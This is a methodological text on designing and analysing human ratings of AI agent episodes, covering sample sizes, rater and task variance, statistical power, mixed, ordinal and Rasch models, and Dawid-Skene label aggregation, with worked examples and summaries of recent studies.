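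In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) applied generalizability theory to more than 30,000 attempts by agents on 22 benchmarks. Programs, not human raters, scored each attempt as a success or failure. Each agent consisted of a language model and a *scaffold*, the software that gives the model tools and carries out its actions. Rankings of complete agents were reliable, with coefficients between 0.94 and 0.99. Rankings of the underlying models from the same data were less reliable, with coefficients between 0.15 and 0.84, because some models did well only with certain scaffolds.

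Most of the benchmarks Hardy and colleagues describe in detail used only two scaffolds, so adding tasks could not solve this problem. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by less than 0.10. If the aim is to rank models across many kinds of work, varying the benchmarks is a better use of the same effort. They predict that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of such a ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75.

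## How many raters and episodes a scoring study needs

Most scoring studies are run to find out which of two agents is better. Their chance of succeeding depends on the number of tasks (*N*), the number of ratings per episode (*K*) and the number of different raters (*R*). Two studies with the same total number of ratings can differ greatly in the smallest gap between agents they can detect.

### The error in a comparison of two agents

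Suppose that two agents attempt the same tasks once each, and that whoever scores one agent's episode on a task also scores the other's. For each task and rater, the researchers subtract the second agent's score from the first's, which cancels the rater's severity and the difficulty of the task. The difference then has four parts:

**difference = true mean difference + task effect + rater effect + remainder**

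The task effect is how much larger the first agent's lead is on this task than usual, through skill or luck. The rater effect is how much more this rater favours the first agent than other raters do. The remainder covers carelessness and personal reactions to particular episodes.

Call the variances of these last three parts *a*, *b* and *c*. The study's result is the mean of all the differences. Every task counts equally, so the mean contains an average of *N* task effects. If the raters share the work equally, it also contains an average of *R* rater effects, and it contains an average of *N* × *K* remainders. Averaging independent values divides their variance by the number of values, so the variance of the result is

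***a*/*N* + *b*/*R* + *c*/(*N* × *K*)**

and its standard error is the square root of this.

This example uses *a* = 4, *b* = 0.25 and *c* = 5.75, for scores from 0 to 10. *b* and *c* add up to 6, twice the remainder in the previous section's pilot, because a difference between two scores contains the error in both. Every design below uses 300 ratings per agent.

| Tasks (*N*) | Ratings per episode (*K*) | Raters (*R*) | *a*/*N* | *b*/*R* | *c*/(*N* × *K*) | Standard error | Detectable difference |
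|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 10 | 0.013 | 0.025 | 0.019 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 3 | 10 | 0.040 | 0.025 | 0.019 | 0.29 | 0.81 |
| 30 | 10 | 10 | 0.133 | 0.025 | 0.019 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| 300 | 1 | 3 | 0.013 | 0.083 | 0.019 | 0.34 | 0.95 |

The last column gives the true difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting (80% *power*), which is 2.8 times the standard error. By the usual 5% rule, a result is statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, random error would put half of all studies below that threshold. For 80% of studies to exceed it, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, and 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8.

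The multiplier of 2.8 is too small for the last row. With one rating per episode, each of the three raters scores a separate set of tasks, so the study has only three independent estimates of the difference. Variation between raters can't be estimated precisely from three values, and a test that accounts for this raises the multiplier to about 5.7 and the smallest detectable difference from 0.95 to about 1.9 points. With ten raters the multiplier is about 3.2, so the smallest difference the first design can detect is about 0.76 points instead of 0.67.

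### Why more tasks can't replace raters

With three raters, *b*/*R* accounts for 72% of the variance, and adding tasks does not reduce this term. Even with unlimited tasks, the standard error would still be 0.29, which is higher than with ten raters and 300 tasks. Using 30 raters instead of three, with the same total number of ratings, would lower the standard error from 0.34 to 0.20.

Having too few tasks sets a similar limit. With 30 tasks, the standard error can't fall below 0.37, however many people score them. Psychologists have the same problem when they use too few experimental items. *A lack of robust cross-domain structural priming effects*, a replication of a language experiment, notes that adding participants eventually stops helping, and it suggests using more items.

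Researchers can't guess *b* from how much raters differ in severity. In a worked example from *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, a tutorial for psychologists, general differences between participants made up 29% of the variance, while differences in how they responded to the experimental condition, which correspond to *b*, made up less than 0.1%. Raters may likewise differ greatly in severity and still agree on how far one agent is ahead of another.

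Leaving *b* out of the analysis makes chance differences look real. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, had 60 crowdworkers score summaries of 100 news articles, then used the ratings to simulate studies comparing equally good systems. A test at the 5% level should find a difference in 5% of such studies, but it found a difference in about 40% when three simulated annotators judged all the summaries and the test treated their ratings as independent.

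The same mistake in the fourth design above would give a standard error of 0.18 instead of 0.34, and about 29% of comparisons between equal agents would look significant, compared with about 14% if there were ten raters. Readers therefore need to know the number of raters, but only 26 of the 95 evaluations that Steen and Markert surveyed described their design in full.

### Sample sizes in earlier studies

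*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) examined 117 comparisons from human evaluations in 41 papers at a leading 2019 language-technology conference. In 69% of the experiments, people rated 100 items or fewer, and in 57% each item got three ratings.

Card and colleagues estimated the power of such studies by simulating new ones, using variances from several large sets of ratings. With the variances typical of most of those datasets, a study with three raters and 100 items had less than 80% power to detect a difference smaller than 2 points out of 10. Even with the least variable ratings, a study of 100 items needed at least ten ratings per item to detect a difference of half a point. The systems in these studies wrote text and are now obsolete, but a team that uses three raters and 100 episodes because an old paper did has no reason to expect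 better power.

Card and colleagues recommended using more workers per item. This is consistent with the table above, where one rating per episode does best, because the table holds the total number of ratings fixed and their recommendation does not. Going from three workers per item to ten more than triples the number of ratings and, if every worker rates every item, the number of different raters too.

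*Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022) found that human evaluations of automatic summaries were often too small to reliably detect small differences between systems. Studies at the time typically used 50 to 100 examples. When two systems were 1 to 2 points apart on ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap, an evaluation of 100 examples had about a 20% chance of detecting the difference (a power of 0.20), and one of 500 examples had about a 50% chance.

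Low power also exaggerates the differences a study finds. Suppose one agent is truly 0.3 points better, and researchers use the second design in the table, which has a standard error of 0.29. Their result will be significant only if they observe a difference of at least 0.57, nearly twice the true one. If they publish only significant results, readers will see an inflated advantage every time, and occasionally an advantage for the wrong agent.

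### The case for one rating per episode

Researchers now disagree about how to divide a fixed budget between more items and more ratings per item. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) recommend one rating per item and as many items as possible. They studied machine translation, where professional translators marked errors and rated the severity of each. The data cover 15 English–German systems and 13 English–Chinese systems, with 181 documents for each language pair. Three raters scored every document, from a pool of seven for English–German and six for English–Chinese.

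The researchers simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings, then checked whether repeated studies agreed. They counted a pair of studies as stable only if every significant difference in the first had the same direction in the second. Studies with one rating per translation were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings per translation and half as many documents.

The formula predicts this, because halving *N* and doubling *K* doubles *a*/*N* and leaves the other two terms unchanged. If ratings are the only expense and *R* stays the same, rating an episode a second time is therefore never better than rating a new one. Steen and Markert found the same in simulations of summary ratings, where giving each annotator different documents always produced more statistical power than having several annotators rate the same ones.

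Stability depended even more on how translations were assigned to raters. For English–German, having one rater score every system's translation of a document roughly doubled stability compared with random assignment. When each rater scored equal numbers of translations from every system but from different documents, most results fell in between. This balances a rater's severity across systems but doesn't remove differences in difficulty between documents.

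Riley and colleagues also recommend that raters share the work equally. If one of ten raters does half the work and the other nine split the rest, the rater term is as large as it would be with only 3.6 equal raters. However, only the English–German data supported equal shares, while the English–Chinese rankings were more stable when a few raters did most of the work. The researchers attribute this to the English–Chinese raters' judgements of single documents, which were unusually noisy even though the raters agreed well on the overall ranking. They also caution that a more stable ranking may be further from the true one.

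### Normalising scores

Riley and colleagues tested whether adjusting the scores could make up for differences between raters. The most effective adjustment was the *z-score*:

**z = (score − rater's mean) / rater's standard deviation**

Standardising each rater's scores gives all raters the same mean and spread. If a rater's scores have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2, an 8 becomes +1 and a 4 becomes −1. Scaling each rater's scores only to a common mean helped less consistently. Giving more weight to raters who marked more errors, on the assumption that they had looked more carefully, also gave inconsistent gains.

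Riley and colleagues recommend z-scores only weakly. The largest improvements came in studies with very uneven workloads or random assignment of translations, both of which they advise against. If every rater scores both agents on the same tasks, subtracting each rater's mean doesn't change the difference between the agents. Dividing by their standard deviation still reduces the influence of raters who use more of the scale.

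Normalising can also erase a real difference. If one rater scores only agent A's episodes and another scores only agent B's, both agents end up with a mean of zero, even if A is much better. The method depends on raters seeing episodes of similar quality, so researchers need to assign episodes evenly before relying on it. Z-scores also lose the original units, so they are unsuitable for checking whether an agent has reached a pass mark.

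All the raters were professionals, and no item had more than three ratings. Untrained crowdworkers might make enough errors to change some of the recommendations, though there is no reason in the formula to expect a different choice between one rating per item and two.

### The case for more than ten

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They simulate two models that answer the same questions as a group of people, such as how toxic a comment is. Model A's answers follow the same distribution as the human answers, while random changes make model B's slightly worse. They then test whether A's answers are significantly closer than B's to the human answers.

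One of their measures was the distance between a model's average answer to an item and the average human answer. For the same total budget, collecting more ratings per item gave stronger evidence on this measure, up to about 100 ratings per item. With 1,000 items, the test needed at least 25 ratings of each. When they instead counted the items on which model A was closer than model B to the human average, adding items helped more than adding ratings per item. Extra ratings made each distance more precise but seldom changed which model was closer.

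The same four researchers extended this to categorical answers in *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025). They fitted their simulation to real sets of human labels and tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings. The table shows the smallest budget that gave a significant result at one fixed level of difference between the models, with the best number of ratings per item. *Accuracy* is how often a model's most common answer matches the most common human answer, and *total variation* is the distance between the full distributions of answers.

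| Labels | Accuracy: budget | Accuracy: best *K* | Total variation: budget | Total variation: best *K* | Total variation: implied items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 | 8 |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 | 6 |
| Offensive comments | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 | 7 |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 categories | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 | 6 |
| Tweets about jobs, 12 categories | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 | 1 |

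Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, summarise the results for a general audience. They recommend more items for checking a model against the majority vote and more raters for capturing the range of opinion. They also say the usual three to five raters per item are often too few, and reliable results often need more than ten.

### Do the two sides disagree?

Much of the conflict arises because the studies estimated different things. Riley and colleagues compared the average scores that raters gave to systems. In the simulations that favoured many ratings, the human answers were the target, and the better model was the one whose answers were closer to them.

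A single rating can't show how divided people are. Suppose that 60% of people would call a comment toxic. Model A calls it toxic 60% of the time, which matches them perfectly, and model B does so 90% of the time. With one answer from each model and one from a person, A disagrees with the person 48% of the time and B only 42%. The worse model looks closer, and adding more comments like this one would make the wrong conclusion more certain. With ten answers from each model and ten from people, the average gap in the share of "toxic" answers is about 0.17 for A and 0.31 for B, so A correctly looks closer.

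The accuracy results fit this explanation, since one or two ratings per item were best in four of the five sets of labels. The fifth set had 12 categories, and with that many, a single answer is a poor guide to the most common one. The best number of ratings also depends on the statistic. For total variation, p-values were lowest with 40 to 240 ratings per item, but confidence intervals were narrowest with one to eight.

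A second reason is that the simulated models differ in an unusually uniform way. Model A matches the human distribution on every item, so B can never truly be closer on any of them. Real agents have strengths and weaknesses, so the better one overall will lose on some tasks. In the formula, *a* is small for the simulation, so using few items does little harm. The best designs for total variation used between one and eight items, which would be far too few to compare two real agents.

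Agent studies that compare average scores or success rates should therefore follow Riley and colleagues by spreading ratings over many tasks. If a developer wants an agent or an automated judge to reproduce the range of human opinion, each item needs ten or more ratings, but the study still needs many items. Homan and colleagues say researchers could adapt their method to ratings of complex outputs, which agents usually produce, but they did not test this.

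### When the same people rate many items

The simulations in both papers treated every rating as if it came from a new person. In May 2026, the same four researchers dropped this assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026). They used bootstrapping on datasets that recorded who gave each label.

In one dataset, 123 people had each rated the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. The researchers resampled the ratings in two ways, either drawing one group of raters for all the conversations or drawing raters separately for each conversation, ignoring who they were. With 5,000 ratings, ignoring the raters' identities made the evidence for a difference in accuracy look stronger than it was, giving a p-value of 0.019 instead of 0.045.

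The other comparison used comments that crowdworkers had rated for toxicity in batches of 20, with the same people rating a whole batch, as is common in crowdsourcing. Accounting for the batches raised the budget needed for a significant result.

| Measure | Ratings needed, batches ignored | Ratings needed, batches modelled | Best *K*, batches modelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 500 | 2,500 | 1 |
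| Recall | 500 | 2,500 | 1 |
| Items on which A is closer | 500 | 2,500 | 4 |
| KL divergence | 500 | 2,500 | 40 |
| F1 score | 500 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Mean absolute error | 500 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | 500 | 1,000 | 10 |

Accuracy, recall and the F1 score compare the most common answers, while mean absolute error, KL divergence and Jensen–Shannon distance compare distributions. The best number of ratings per item again depends on which kind of metric a study uses. The fivefold increases are approximate because the researchers tested only certain budgets, and none between 1,000 and 2,500.

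The formula explains the direction of these results. Treating every rating as if it came from a different person means replacing *R* with *N* × *K*. In the first design of the worked example, this shrinks the rater term from 0.025 to less than 0.001.

It also suggests another reason why more ratings per item can look useful. When every rater scores everything, as in the chatbot data, *K* and *R* are the same number, so increasing one increases the other. With *a*, *b* and *c* as before and 300 ratings per agent, the best design of this kind has four raters who each score 75 tasks, and its standard error is 0.37. If ten raters split 300 tasks between them instead, the standard error is 0.24. The benefit comes from having more raters, who don't all need to score the same episodes.

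### Repeated attempts by the same agent

Luck in single attempts can also change which agent comes out ahead. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Automatic tests scored the attempts, so none of the variation came from raters. An agent's best and worst success rates across its ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent and its settings. The variation remained even when they set the language model's temperature to zero, which should make it choose the same words each time. They estimate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark, and a 1-point improvement about 36.

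The problem is worse on a single task. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) tested six combinations of agent and language model, 52 times each, on improving a program that predicts late flights. The typical standard deviation between runs of the same combination was 0.0107 on the study's accuracy measure, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst combinations' averages. With three runs of each, comparisons put the weaker combination ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Telling the agents apart reliably would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

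To include repeated attempts in the formula, split *a* into *a*₁, for lasting differences in how the agents handle each task, and *a*₂, for luck in a single attempt. If each agent attempts every task *M* times and *K* people rate each attempt, the variance is

**(*a*₁ + *a*₂/*M*)/*N* + *b*/*R* + *c*/(*N* × *M* × *K*)**

Suppose *a*₁ is 1.5 and *a*₂ is 2.5, which add up to the earlier 4, and a team has only 100 tasks and ten raters. If three people rate one attempt per task, the standard error is 0.29. Having one person rate each of three attempts per task takes the same number of ratings and lowers the standard error to 0.26. When new attempts are easy to produce, rating a new one is more useful than rating an old one again, unless the study needs a dependable verdict on each episode, for instance to decide whether an agent broke a safety rule.

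Adding new tasks helps even more, since 300 tasks with one attempt each give 0.24. Repeated attempts help most when tasks are scarce. *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of 65 scientific problems, averages five attempts per task and resamples the tasks to calculate confidence intervals. It distinguished between the agents in 45 of the 55 pairs it compared. GPT-6.2 Astra led the related Sol model by 5.2 points out of 100, but the interval ran from 0.0 to 10.5, so 325 attempts by each agent were barely enough to show which was better.

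### From a pilot to a sample size

Researchers should first choose the smallest difference in scores that would change their decision. For example, a team might switch to a new agent only if it scored at least 0.7 points higher. The difference found in a pilot is a poor substitute, because an estimate from a small pilot can easily be too large or too small.

The team then runs a pilot to estimate *a*, *b* and *c*. Six raters might score both agents on the same 20 tasks, which takes 240 ratings. An analysis of variance of the differences gives three mean squares, as in the reliability pilot earlier. If they are 29.75 for tasks, 10.75 for raters and 5.75 for the remainder, then

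- *c* = 5.75
- *a* = (29.75 − 5.75) / 6 = 4
- *b* = (10.75 − 5.75) / 20 = 0.25

The estimate of *b* comes from only six people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from zero to about 3, so the team should plan for a value higher than 0.25. One reasonable choice is the upper limit of a one-sided 80% interval, which is about 0.86 here.

With 300 tasks and one rating per episode, the task term and the remainder add up to 0.0325, and the rater term is *b*/*R*. The multiplier also depends on the number of raters, so the team has to try several values of *R*. If *b* is 0.25, 13 raters give a standard error of 0.227 and a multiplier of about 3.06, which is just enough to detect 0.7 points with 80% power. If *b* is 0.86, the team needs 33 raters. Having 33 people score about nine tasks each takes the same number of ratings as having 13 score about 23 each, so planning for the higher *b* adds only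 recruitment and training.

More ratings per episode may be worthwhile if tasks are expensive. For a given number of raters, the best value is

***K* = √[(*c*/*a*) × (cost of a task / cost of a rating)]**

where the cost of a task includes running both agents on it, and a rating means one person scoring both episodes. If a task costs four times as much as a rating, *K* is √(5.75/4 × 4) = 2.4, so two or three people should score each episode. If tasks cost almost nothing, one is enough.

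The formula is an approximation, so the last step is to simulate the planned study. In the procedure Card and colleagues describe, a program generates ratings with the assumed difference and variances, runs the planned statistical test, and records whether the result is significant and in the right direction. After many repetitions, the share of successes is the power. The simulation will overstate the power unless it lets raters differ in which agent they prefer as well as in severity. A simulation can also handle pass-or-fail scores, unequal workloads and missing ratings.

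*Roleplay-doh* (2024) used this method to plan an evaluation of AI-simulated patients for training counsellors. The simulation estimated 80% power with five judges, but it ran only 300 trials, so the estimate could be off by four or five percentage points. Card and colleagues report that their simulations took only minutes on a laptop, so a team can run thousands of repetitions and test a range of assumptions.

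The simulation should test the same question as the study. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) planned for 200 dialogues with five raters each, which gave 80% power to detect an intraclass correlation as low as 0.06. That is enough to show that raters agree more than they would by chance. But if the correlation were 0.06, the average of five ratings would have a reliability of only 0.24. The calculation also doesn't show how small a difference between two systems the study could detect.

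A study with one rating per episode can't measure agreement, so the team should have a second person score a random subset, perhaps 50 of the 300 tasks. The team should also fix the total number of ratings in advance. Checking the results every few days and stopping as soon as one agent is significantly ahead would push the false positive rate far above 5%.

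## Comparing agents when raters differ

Suppose agents A and B each have 20 episodes, and each episode gets one rating. A's episodes all deserve a 7 and B's all deserve a 5. One rater scores everything a point too high, and another scores everything a point too low. The lenient rater happens to score 15 of A's episodes and 5 of B's, and the severe rater scores the rest.

| | Lenient rater | Severe rater | Agent's mean |
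|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 8 (15 episodes) | 6 (5 episodes) | 7.5 |
| Agent B | 6 (5 episodes) | 4 (15 episodes) | 4.5 |
| Rater's mean | 7.5 | 4.5 | 6.0 |

A's raw average is three points higher than B's, although the true gap is two. The extra point appears because most of A's scores come from the lenient rater and most of B's from the severe one.

Subtracting each rater's mean from that rater's scores corrects for leniency but understates the gap between the agents. The lenient rater's scores become 0.5 for A and −1.5 for B, and the severe rater's become 1.5 and −0.5. A now averages 0.75 and B averages −0.75, a gap of 1.5, although each rater scored A 2 points above B. The lenient rater's mean is 1.5 points above the overall mean, but only one point of this is leniency. The other half point comes from having seen more of the better agent, and subtracting the mean removes that as well.

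Estimating the agent and rater effects together gives the right answer. The analyst looks for one value per agent and one adjustment per rater that reproduce all the scores. Both raters scored A two points above B, so the only solution puts the agents two points apart and the raters two points apart.

If each rater had scored ten episodes by each agent, all three methods would have given a gap of 2. The uneven split above also makes the 40 ratings only as informative as 30 balanced ones, because each rater scored just five episodes by one of the agents. If the lenient rater had scored all of A's episodes and the severe rater all of B's, no analysis could have separated the difference between the agents from the difference between the raters.

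### Paired differences and mixed models

The simplest analysis uses pairs in which the same rater scored both agents on the same task. Subtracting one score from the other leaves the true gap, a task effect, a rater effect and a remainder, as in the previous section. Raters don't need to share any episodes, because each rater's scores for one agent are compared with that rater's own scores for the other. The analyst should still list the average gap for each rater, since one enthusiastic rater can produce the whole result.

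Leaving out one rater at a time tests whether a difference between agents depends on a single rater. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists*, the AI stayed ahead of the human audiologists whichever of the four raters the researchers left out.

A paired analysis has to discard any score that lacks a partner. A *mixed model* uses all of them:

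**score = agent + rater + task + (rater × agent) + remainder**

Agents are *fixed effects*, meaning the model estimates a separate value for each one. Raters and tasks are *random effects*, meaning the model treats them as samples from larger populations and describes them mainly by their variances. They are *crossed* because each rater scores many tasks and different raters can score the same task. The rater × agent term allows raters to differ in how much they favour a given agent.

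*Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) applied a model of this kind to experts' ratings of AI counsellors talking to simulated clients. The model had fixed effects for the counsellor and for the client's age and sex, and random effects for the expert and the transcript. To test whether the counsellors differed at all, the researchers compared this model with the same model without the counsellor effect.

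Differences in rater severity can be the largest source of variation in such data. *Too Late to Prune* (2026) fitted a mixed model to ratings of human teams' creative proposals. Rater severity accounted for 54% of the random variation in scores, compared with 10% for differences between teams. The model still detected the effect of interest, which was 0.39 points (95% interval 0.11 to 0.67), even though the standard deviation of rater severity was 1.04 points.

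Both models let raters differ in severity but not in which agent or condition they favoured. Their intervals may therefore be too narrow, for the reasons given in the previous section. *Too Late to Prune* also repeated its analysis without each rater in turn, and the effect remained each time, which is somewhat reassuring.

Random effects have another drawback when there are few raters. Part of the difference between two raters' means could be due to chance, so a mixed model shrinks its estimates of severity towards zero, which leaves some of the difference in severity in the comparison between agents. If severity has a variance of 1 in the opening example and everything else in a single score has a variance of 4, the mixed model estimates a gap of 2.2 instead of 2. With few raters and an uneven assignment, it is safer to treat the raters as fixed effects too.

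You can check whether the data link the raters well enough by drawing a line from each rater to every agent that the rater scored. If the raters and agents form two groups with no line between them, the scores can't show how agents in one group compare with agents in the other. Mixed-model software will still estimate the difference, but the estimate depends entirely on the assumption that the two groups of raters are equally severe on average.

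Misfit shows up in the residuals, the differences between the actual scores and those the model predicts. A rater whose residuals are positive for weak episodes and negative for strong ones is scoring too close to the middle of the scale.

### Ordinal models

The models so far assume that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. An *ordinal model* drops this assumption. It places each episode on a continuous scale of quality and estimates where the boundaries between the scores lie:

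**log[*P*(score ≥ *k*) / *P*(score < *k*)] = agent + rater + task − τₖ**

Each boundary has its own threshold, τₖ, and the thresholds can be any distance apart. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of reaching score *k*.

Log-odds give more weight than averages do to changes near the ends of a scale. Suppose one developer raises the share of episodes with a top score from 50% to 58%, and another raises it from 90% to 98%. Both have gained eight percentage points, but the second has cut the share of episodes without a top score by four-fifths. The gains in log-odds are 0.32 and 1.69. The ordinal model is therefore useful when lenient raters give nearly everything a 5, because a real gap between agents then produces only a small difference in averages.

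The basic ordinal model assumes that the gap between two agents is the same at every boundary, which can be checked simply by calculating the gap at each boundary separately. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists judged the significance of individual points in peer reviews on a three-level scale. Points by the top-rated human reviewers reached at least the middle level 84% of the time and the top level 53% of the time, compared with 68% and 38% for the lowest-rated human reviewers. The gap in log-odds is 0.95 at the lower boundary and 0.63 at the upper one. The better reviewers therefore stood out more for avoiding trivial points than for making important ones, which a single figure for the gap would not show.

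An ordinal model needs the same links between raters as a mixed model, and enough ratings in every category to estimate the thresholds. If raters rarely use a category, the analyst may have to merge it with a neighbouring one.

### The many-facet Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model, introduced earlier as a description of raters' habits, can also adjust their scores. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, use a version that gives each rater separate thresholds:

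**log(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = θₙ − δᵢ − αⱼ − τⱼₖ**

As before, θ is the quality of the episode, δ the difficulty of the question and α the rater's severity. The threshold τⱼₖ now depends on the rater *j* as well as the score *k*. The model estimates the quality of every episode, and an agent's result is the average of the estimates for its episodes.

The severity term moves all of a rater's scores up or down, while the thresholds describe how the rater uses the scale. Suppose the scores are poor, fair and good, and θ, δ and α are all 0. A rater with thresholds at −0.5 and 0.5 will call the episode fair 45% of the time. A rater with thresholds at −2 and 2 will do so 79% of the time, so widely spaced thresholds indicate a preference for the middle. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish are inconsistent about whether wide or narrow spacing indicates this preference, but they correctly interpret a large value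 of their index, the standard deviation of a rater's thresholds, as a sign of it.

This model needs stronger links between raters than a mixed model does because each episode has its own quality. If only one person scores an episode, a low score could mean a bad episode or a severe rater. Raters therefore have to be linked by shared episodes, either directly or through other raters. If A and B share episodes, and B and C do too, the model can compare A with C. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five raters per item and warn that repeated ratings are not enough if separate groups of raters never overlap. A study that follows the earlier advice to spread its ratings over many tasks can have every rater score one small common set of episodes and divide the rest among them.

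Estimating separate thresholds for each rater also takes a lot of data. A seven-point scale has six thresholds, so 15 raters have 90, and a rater who never gives a 1 or a 2 provides no information about their lowest thresholds. With a small dataset, it is better for all raters to share one set of thresholds.

To find raters whose scores don't fit the model, analysts compare each score with the model's prediction. They divide each difference by its expected size, square the result and average the squares for each rater. The average should be about 1. By convention, analysts consider a rater erratic if the average is above 1.5 and suspiciously predictable if it is below 0.5.

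### Recent studies of raters

Four studies from 2026 applied Rasch models to ratings of or by AI systems. All four used short texts rather than agent episodes. A summary takes a minute to read, and everything the rater needs is on the page. Raters of a long recording differ in what they notice as well as in severity, so correcting for severity may help less.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalysed scores that 15 trained raters gave to summaries of 639 news articles. The summaries came from 19 sources: 17 versions of language models, human writers, and a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the article. Raters scored coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality from 1 to 7. Agreement was modest, with weighted kappas of 0.31 to 0.50, and most raters rarely used the lower scores.

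In the raw averages, T5 ranked first among the language models, and a model trained with human feedback ranked third. After the Rasch adjustment, two models trained with human feedback ranked above all other sources, including human writers. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some sources had looked good only because lenient raters scored them.

The design of the original study makes this explanation doubtful. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they were given, so each source was scored by a similar mix of raters, and differences in rater severity should largely have cancelled out in the raw averages. Some of the change also appeared without any correction for raters, since a similar statistical model with no rater terms had already moved one of the human-feedback models from third place to second.

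The larger problem is that the analysis fitted a separate model to each of the 19 sources, because a joint model with a term for the source could not be estimated. Each model has its own zero point, so the sources can't be compared until the 19 scales are aligned, and the paper describes no step for doing this. A single model of all the summaries, with no term for the source, would avoid the problem, since a source's quality is the average quality of its summaries. The 371 summaries that at least two raters scored would link the raters. The paper calls its results a proof of concept, and they are more useful for showing how to set up such a correction than for showing which summariser is best.

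In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted one Rasch model to eight people's ratings of 1,600 summaries and another to ratings by 17 language models. The people's individual scores on a five-point scale typically differed from the Rasch model's predictions by about 0.9 points, even after adjustment for each rater's severity.

The researchers then compared the two sets of quality estimates. The rank correlation between the estimates from the seven largest language models and those from all eight people was 0.41. It rose to 0.69 when the researchers dropped the five crowdworkers, leaving three experts. The statistical model had already removed differences in severity, so the crowdworkers must have differed from the experts in some other way, such as ranking the summaries differently or making more random errors. The result shows that adjusting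 for severity does not make different groups of raters interchangeable, although agreement with language models doesn't prove that the experts were right.

Cong and colleagues also averaged the size of the residuals for each summary and quality, which shows where raters differ most from the model's predictions. People had large residuals in 57% of cases for coherence and 43% for relevance. An agent study could use the same averages to choose which episodes to watch again.

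Sachdeva and Boudol show how to place new raters on an existing scale. They started with 70 social media comments, each of which more than 200 people had rated for hatefulness. They fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values estimated from people's ratings, then had nine language models answer the same questions and estimated only the models' severities and thresholds. All nine were more inclined than the median person to call a comment hateful. A team that hires new raters each year could do the same with a set of reference episodes.

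However, one severity value per rater was not enough. Sachdeva and Boudol added a term for each combination of model and question, and 30 of the 90 terms were statistically significant. The language models were more likely to apply the general label "hate speech" than their overall severity implied, but generally less likely to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence. Correcting each model by a single amount would have made some of its answers worse.

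A rater's severity can also depend on the quality of the work. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models grade 977 Brazilian school essays from 0 to 1,000. Their average scores ranged from 30 points above the human reference to 189 points below it. The models also graded four sets of English essays, in which two trained people had marked each essay. The models were harsher on good essays than on weak ones in two sets, showed no such pattern in the third, and showed the reverse in the fourth.

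Sunkavalli then corrected each model's scores by a constant, estimated from 100 human-scored essays. The typical error on other essays fell from 191 points to 160. With a pass mark of 600, one severe model had wrongly failed 56% of all the essays. After the correction it wrongly failed 10%, but it wrongly passed 16%, up from 1%. Correcting for severity fixes a rater's average score but can't make the rater better at telling good essays from bad ones.

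### Combining success and failure labels

When several people judge whether an episode succeeded, most studies take the majority verdict, which gives every rater the same influence. Suppose one rater is right 95% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, with independent errors. The majority will be right only 82% of the time, so ignoring the two weaker raters would give better results.

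Dawid and Skene published the best-known alternative in 1979. It describes each rater by a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often the rater gives each label to episodes of each true type. For a given episode, the probability that the true label is *c* is proportional to

**μ_*c* × Π π_*r*(rater *r*'s label | *c*)**

where μ_*c* is how common label *c* is overall, and the product multiplies together each rater's probability of giving the label they gave if *c* is true. If successes and failures are equally common, the strong rater reports a failure and both weak raters report a success, the odds of a failure are (0.95/0.05) to (0.6/0.4)², or about 8.4 to 1. The method records a failure, with a probability of 89%.

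Nobody knows the raters' accuracy at the start, so the method estimates it in rounds:

1. Take the majority verdict on every episode.
2. Estimate each rater's confusion matrix by comparing their labels with those verdicts.
3. Use the matrices to recalculate the probability of each verdict.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

Dawid and Skene's method helps most when raters make one kind of mistake more often than another. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated annotators who missed true cases more often than they raised false alarms. With three labels per item, majority vote was right 79.4% of the time and Dawid and Skene's method 88.1%. Weighting each annotator by a single accuracy figure did no better than majority vote, so the gain came from using separate rates for the two kinds of error. Raters looking for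 safety violations in long transcripts may also miss real violations more often than they report false ones.

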